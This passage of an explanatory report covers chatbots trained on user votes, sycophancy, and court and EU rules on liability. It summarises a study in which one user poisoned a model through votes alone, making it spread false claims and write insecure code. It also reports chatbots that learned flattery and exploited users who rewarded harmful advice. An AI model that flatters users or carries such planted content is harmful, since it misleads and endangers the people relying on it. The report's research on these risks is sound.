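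Some groups of users do share an intention. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o made the same demand and knew that others were making it. A team of programmers can agree on how it wants its code written. These groups could tell a developer what they wanted without anyone adding up their reactions.

### One person who votes many times

One person can also vote several times, so a vote total doesn't measure how many people prefer an answer. With uneven voting, the 100 café users together cast an average of 2.8 votes for the agreeing answer and 0.3 for the candid one. One determined person who voted for the candid answer three more times would reverse the result. Here that would help the average user, but someone with worse motives could swing a result the same way.

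*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant false content in a model for everyone else. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. After training on feedback that included the attacker's votes, the models repeated false claims about an imaginary animal, produced invented financial news and wrote insecure code, even in conversations unlike the attacker's. A few hundred malicious interactions were enough, and the models' general abilities hardly changed, so a company that checked only those abilities would probably miss the problem.

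Hillel and colleagues trained only small open models, using simulated records of users' votes. In one set of tests, a tenth of the feedback was malicious, a much larger share than one person could supply to a service like ChatGPT. But they cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, so a large service's size may protect it less than it seems to. They also tried the attacker's prompts on GPT-5, a commercial model, but didn't train it on the malicious votes. Large companies also filter their data, which might catch some malicious votes.

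The attack works best on topics where few others vote. Millions of people may react to a chatbot's tone, but hardly anyone asks about an obscure drug or a small company, so a few votes could determine what the chatbot says about them.

A developer can limit how many votes each person has, look for suspicious patterns and check factual claims separately. These are decisions about whose reactions count, and they can exclude honest people too, as X's filter for Community Notes raters does. For example, a doctor who repeatedly marks down answers containing the same medical error may look much like an attacker.

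### What a developer can do with a divided vote

One way to keep the disagreement visible, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people may be judging the answer by different standards. The developer can then look into the disagreement, or have the system score each answer by the low end of its range.

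They tested this on comparisons in which some labels favored the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no indication of which standard applied. On pairs of answers to prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules, an ordinary reward model scored the rule-breaking answer higher in 25 percent of cases, and the more cautious version in 13 percent. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts, at 66 percent compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

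In the café example, the method could show that users disagreed, but not that the investors stood to lose five times as much as the others gained. Scoring by the low end also gives a small, strongly opposed group nearly a veto. That may be right if they are about to lose their savings, but less so if they object to a chatbot discussing evolution.

The developer could also give some groups more weight. Coyne discusses "jury learning", in which a model predicts how each annotator would judge an answer and the developer decides which groups make up the jury. Coyne also describes a method that prioritizes the groups the model serves worst. If each investor's vote counted five times, the candid answer would win by 150 to 70. But the developer would have to know who the investors were and how much they stood to lose.

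A developer could learn some of this by asking each person for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions, reveal what kinds of users there are and how common each kind is, which one comparison cannot. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. Even then, the developer would have to decide what counts as fair. For example, one answer might be worth 2 units to every user, and another might be worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Adding up the values produces a tie, while multiplying them favors the first answer, which everyone values equally.

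Personalization avoids some of these choices. If the chatbot agreed with the 70 users who benefit from agreement and gave the 30 investors the candid answer, users would be better off by an average of 0.7 units than if everyone got the candid answer. But mistakenly agreeing with an investor loses 5 units, while mistakenly giving the candid answer to someone who is joking loses only 1. The chatbot should therefore agree only if it is more than five sixths sure that the person has nothing at stake. Training on votes would not teach it this caution, because votes don't record the size of the loss. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

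The remaining option is to treat the total only as evidence. From a 70–30 vote, the developer would learn that most people enjoy the agreeing answer and that a large minority does not. The developer could then ask the minority why, follow up with both groups, and decide how the chatbot should behave. To act on that decision, the developer could use a method from Shapira and colleagues, who penalize agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from making it more common. In the café example, if everyone voted, the penalty would subtract 0.85 from the agreeing answer's score, and the chatbot would agree half of the time, as it did originally.

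To make the candid answer more common than that, the developer would need a larger penalty and a reason for it that did not come from the vote, such as the investors' savings or its own written rule against flattery. The chatbot would then also keep asking the 70 people who were only joking who would pay for soggy cereal, and the developer would have to justify that to them.

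## Where courts and regulators place responsibility

A company whose chatbot flatters people into bad decisions could argue that its users chose the flattery by giving flattering answers the most votes. Courts have mostly heard this kind of argument from social media companies. In the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury, the judge let the companies argue that the user had liked what she saw, but did not accept this as a reason to end the case.

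### K.G.M. v. Meta

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the trial. She said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child, and that this had worsened her anxiety and depression. According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their platforms for compulsive use, rather than blaming any single post or video. Feeds had no natural stopping point, videos played automatically, and recommendation systems kept selecting material to hold her attention.

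The companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had limited that defense in October 2023, in a ruling on a large group of similar suits. According to the court's later *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024), the court dismissed the product liability claims but allowed the negligence claim, which alleges a failure to take reasonable care. The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023) quotes Kuhl's contrast between "unsophisticated minors" and companies with "total control" over how their platforms worked.

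Kuhl applied the same distinction when the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) refused to dismiss K.G.M.'s case before trial. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led her to other people's posts, so any harm came from the posts. Kuhl answered that a feature can itself cause harm, even if it does so by keeping someone watching. Section 230 covers the decision to publish a post, but not the design of a feature that harms people regardless of which posts they see. Kuhl similarly rejected Meta's free speech defense because endless scrolling is not comparable to an editor's choice of what to include in a collection.

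Meta also made a simple version of the "users chose it" argument, pointing out that K.G.M. had used Instagram and not Facebook because she preferred Instagram's content. Kuhl accepted that K.G.M.'s reason for starting might be relevant to the cause of her injury, but there was also evidence that the way Instagram interacted with her over time had contributed, and a jury would have to weigh the two.

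Training a recommender on reactions is harder to classify than infinite scroll, because infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, while a recommender selects which posts to show. Meta asked for a separate ruling that Section 230 barred claims about recommended content, and Google asked for one about YouTube's curated feeds. Kuhl refused both because California courts can't decide part of a claim at that stage. The order therefore leaves open whether a company could be liable solely for training a recommender to maximize engagement.

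On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury also found malice, which allowed it to award punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70 percent of each sum, or $4.2 million in total, and YouTube owed the remaining $1.8 million. The jurors split 10 to 2, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, cited by MLex.

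On June 9, Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 argument, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) quotes the court as finding substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors. The center, which represents K.G.M., chose the quotations. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The case could affect thousands of similar suits, but a trial verdict doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court could still draw the line between publishing and design differently.

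Few of the cases that followed have tested that line. One day before the Los Angeles verdict, jurors in New Mexico had decided that Meta owed $375 million in a case about child safety, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026). In July another California plaintiff dropped a test case, and Meta said it had paid nothing (TechCrunch, *Social media addiction lawsuit against Meta is dropped*, 2026). Meta then settled with a different plaintiff during jury selection in the fall (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday, which ended that trial without a verdict.

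The largest settlement was with state governments, which alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. A federal judge approved a deal worth $17.1 billion with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. IAPP reported that the terms include a default daily time limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Time limits reduce exposure to a recommender regardless of what it has learned to maximize, but they don't require anyone to decide how much a click should count.

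### Anderson v. TikTok

In August 2024, a federal appeals court used different reasoning to let a suit proceed despite Section 230. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended the video on her For You page, its personalized feed. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit, but the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived it.

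The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided the month before, in which the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its content standards. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. TikTok could therefore be sued for recommending the video, though it could still defend itself on other grounds.

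Kuhl and the Third Circuit both allowed suits to proceed, but for nearly opposite reasons, although the Daily Journal describes them as having reached the same conclusion. Kuhl allowed the K.G.M. suit because endless scrolling is not editorial expression, while the Third Circuit allowed Anderson's because a personalized feed is editorial expression. A company that wins free speech protection for its feed in the Third Circuit therefore weakens its Section 230 defense. Appeals courts disagree on the question, and Hilbert notes that the Supreme Court has not settled it.

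*Moody* did not rule out the argument that users chose what they saw. The Supreme Court expressly did not address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of the company's own. Such a feed might not count as the company's own expression. The Third Circuit did not have to decide that question because TikTok's feed allegedly also used age and other personal information. But even a feed based only on behavior would depend on the company's choices, such as how much a reply counts compared with a like.

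Section 230 is less useful as a defense for a chatbot's developer, because nobody else wrote the answer. Hilbert considers it irrelevant when a language model generates its own output. The developer might reply that users helped produce the answer by rewarding earlier ones, but a user who leaves a heart supplies no words, so it would be odd to call that user the author.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

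Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

The company argued that product liability law did not apply because it covers things, and a chatbot provides words. Conway allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. That ruling is narrower than Hilbert's description of it, in which Conway treats an entire chatbot as a product. The company also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech, which is a version of the argument that users chose the output. Conway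 let the company raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

This division is hard to apply when the alleged defect is in the training. Hilbert suggests asking whether someone can state the claim without mentioning particular content. "The company gave thumbs-ups too much weight and did not test for flattery" passes this test, although the injury still came through words. A plaintiff would usually also need to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Meta's experiment with different weights on hearts is a good example of such evidence, but a company that never ran one would have no comparable evidence to hand over.

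Conway ruled on whether the suit could proceed, so the allegations remained unproven. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, which means no jury will decide whether the app was defective.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent through its memory, humanlike manner and tendency to affirm whatever a user felt. They also allege that the company cut safety testing short to release the model ahead of a competitor, and that the chatbot gave their son information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had also weakened its rules for conversations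 about self-harm in order to keep users engaged.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November, arguing that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and all users from getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. The company was blaming him for how he used the finished model, not for having helped to train it.

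Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the GPT-4o update it later withdrew for flattering users, so the thumbs-up data added in that update could not have affected his conversations. OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which might have made it more agreeable. To prove that this training contributed to his death, his parents would need evidence of how earlier versions behaved with and without it.

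OpenAI has that evidence if anyone does. Georgetown Law listed questions that the company's public accounts of HH left unanswered, including who authorized the release, what internal documents showed about the risk, and how OpenAI told users afterwards that their conversations might have been unsafe. A lawsuit can force a company to answer such questions, even if the plaintiff loses.

Seven more suits were filed in California courts on one day in November 2025. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking, according to *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026). A Canadian mother has sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In a separate Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty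 to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

In October 2026 Hilbert counted dozens of suits linking chatbots to psychotic breakdowns or suicide, many still in progress. The complaints show what the plaintiffs believe, but they do not establish that training on reactions harmed anyone. As OpenAI's defense in Florida shows, much will also depend on whether courts ask if a company could foresee a particular user's actions or only if it could foresee the general risk.

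### Human oversight and feedback loops in the AI Act

American courts usually consider responsibility after someone has been hurt. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties in advance, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery or medical devices.

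Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A user who taps a heart hasn't been assigned this task and couldn't stop the system.

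This oversight, however, covers only how a system is used. A recruiter who can overrule a hiring system's ranking may satisfy Article 14 without knowing what the system learned from or what it was trained to maximize. The Act makes the provider responsible for those matters, requiring it to manage risks, document how it built the system and monitor it after release.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data from which the system later learns. Suppose a hiring system ranks men slightly higher than equally qualified women. If recruiters mostly open the profiles at the top and the system treats each opened profile as a success, men will rise further in the next ranking, even if the recruiters never preferred men.

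A chatbot that flatters users, receives heart reactions and then learns to flatter more is in a similar loop. It is less clear whether its flattery counts as a "biased output", because the provision seems to be mainly about discrimination and systematic error. The Act also doesn't define when a system "continues to learn". Cursor's model, for example, can change every few hours but not during a conversation. If retraining in batches didn't count, a company could avoid the rule by pausing briefly between updates.

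Continued training can also require the provider to assess the system again if it amounts to a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count. A provider could therefore plan to retrain a hiring system every month on recruiters' decisions, within stated limits on its error rate. If the provider later added a reward for how often recruiters returned to the product, and accuracy fell below the required level, the system would need a new assessment. A different company that made such a change would take over the provider's duties.

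These rules would make a company write down how it intends to learn from reactions, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Most ordinary chatbots will remain outside the high-risk rules even then. A chatbot that suggests recipes or provides company is not on the list, however many people use it. It could become high-risk if a business used it to screen job applicants. Otherwise, its provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The developer of the underlying model must separately document it and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce risks to society.

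The Act's ban on manipulation may matter more for chatbots. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission recognizes that a system can learn such techniques because they succeed in training on human feedback, even if its developer never intended it. Williams's experiments produced a similar result, with chatbots learning to exploit the few users who rewarded harmful advice. But a regulator would have to prove significant harm or its likelihood, so a chatbot's praise for a bad business idea would not be enough.

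### The Digital Services Act

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, regulates recommender systems more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users, for example by their past clicks.

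These large platforms must also assess the risks that their design creates, including risks to mental health and to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, such as changing the recommender. The Commission can act if a company has failed to assess or reduce a risk, and can impose fines of up to 6 percent of annual worldwide turnover. Unlike a plaintiff in a lawsuit, it doesn't have to prove that a particular feature made a particular person ill.

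In February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok change the recommender as well as the features around it. TikTok may examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

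The Digital Services Act covers search engines and services that carry other people's content, so a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit it well, but the Act could still apply to part of the product. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in 2025, well above the Act's threshold for very large search engines. Meta's chatbots are built into Instagram, and the duty to assess risks extends to systems related to a platform, so the Commission could arguably ask Meta how much weight its chatbots' training gives to heart reactions. It would be harder to ask this of the maker of a stand-alone companion app.

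### Whether "users chose it" works as a defense

The legal routes differ in how closely they examine the choice of reward:

| Route | Who is responsible | What someone must show | Does it reach the choice of reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in K.G.M. | The company that designs and runs the service | Careless design or operation that was a substantial factor in an injury | Yes, if the court treats the reward as design |
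| Product liability, as in Garcia | The maker, and possibly suppliers of parts | A defect that caused an injury | Possibly, as a design defect |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly the provider; also the organization using the system | A failure to meet the listed duties | Partly, through risk management, feedback loops and planned changes |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Provider or user organization | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Only through its effects |
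| Digital Services Act | The platform | A failure to explain, assess or reduce a risk | Yes, for recommender systems |

None of these routes makes users responsible for what a model learns from their reactions, but a user's own conduct can still matter to a claim. K.G.M.'s preference for Instagram's content was relevant to what had caused her injury, though the jury divided the whole $3 million in compensation between the companies. OpenAI's misuse defense could reduce or defeat the Raines' claim if a jury accepted it.

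A company would find it much harder to rely on the reactions of other users. A person can sometimes lose a claim by knowingly accepting a risk, as a skier does. But nobody can accept a risk for a stranger by leaving a heart reaction, and 70 votes for flattery do not show that any of the 30 people who lost money agreed to it. The defense would be strongest against an adult who had asked for GPT-4o back after OpenAI explained its flattery. Even then, the company would have to show that the person understood the danger that later caused the harm, and that danger might be much more serious than excessive praise.

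### Hilbert's four gaps

Hilbert argues that existing law can handle most harms from AI because an output can be traced back through the layers of human decisions behind it. Four gaps in the law remain, and training on user reactions widens each of them.

When several companies contribute to a system, working out how much each should pay is difficult. Google didn't run the app in *Garcia*, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied technology while knowing the risks. Hilbert's suggestions include following the American rules for cleaning up toxic waste, which hold every contributor liable and require any that claims a smaller share to prove it. Another is a fund like the one for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on every dose. About 60 percent of that fund's awards are settlements made without a finding that the vaccine was to blame. A rule that covered every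 contributor would need an exception for users, or millions of people would be liable for pressing a button. The rule could instead cover only those who decided how to use the reactions.

Victims also have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For a model trained on user reactions, the company could do this by producing tests that vary how heavily training weighted those reactions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, similarly lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

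The third gap is that product liability traditionally depends on whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer. Hilbert is mainly concerned with customers who later remove a model's safeguards, which should shift responsibility towards them. Training on user reactions raises a different problem, because the developer still controls the model as it changes after release. The new directive also handles this better than the older approach. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer can't escape liability for a defective update under its control by showing that the original version was safe. A court would still need to know which version the injured person used, so companies would have to keep old models and records of their rewards.

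Finally, lawsuits are slow. K.G.M. sued in 2023, won in 2026 and now faces an appeal. A company that released a model every five hours would go through several thousand versions in that time. HH was available for only a few days. Hilbert points out that government testing institutes have the expertise to evaluate AI but can't order a recall, while regulators with enforcement powers each cover only one field, such as medicine or finance. Hilbert proposes an agency with both the expertise and the enforcement powers. It would be modeled partly on the US Food and Drug Administration and could require approval before the riskiest systems reach the public.

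An agency could hardly examine a new version every five hours. It could more easily approve the plan for producing new versions, including which reactions count, how much weight they may have and which test results would stop a release. The AI Act already does something similar by exempting planned changes from a new assessment, but only for high-risk systems, and the provider writes the plan.
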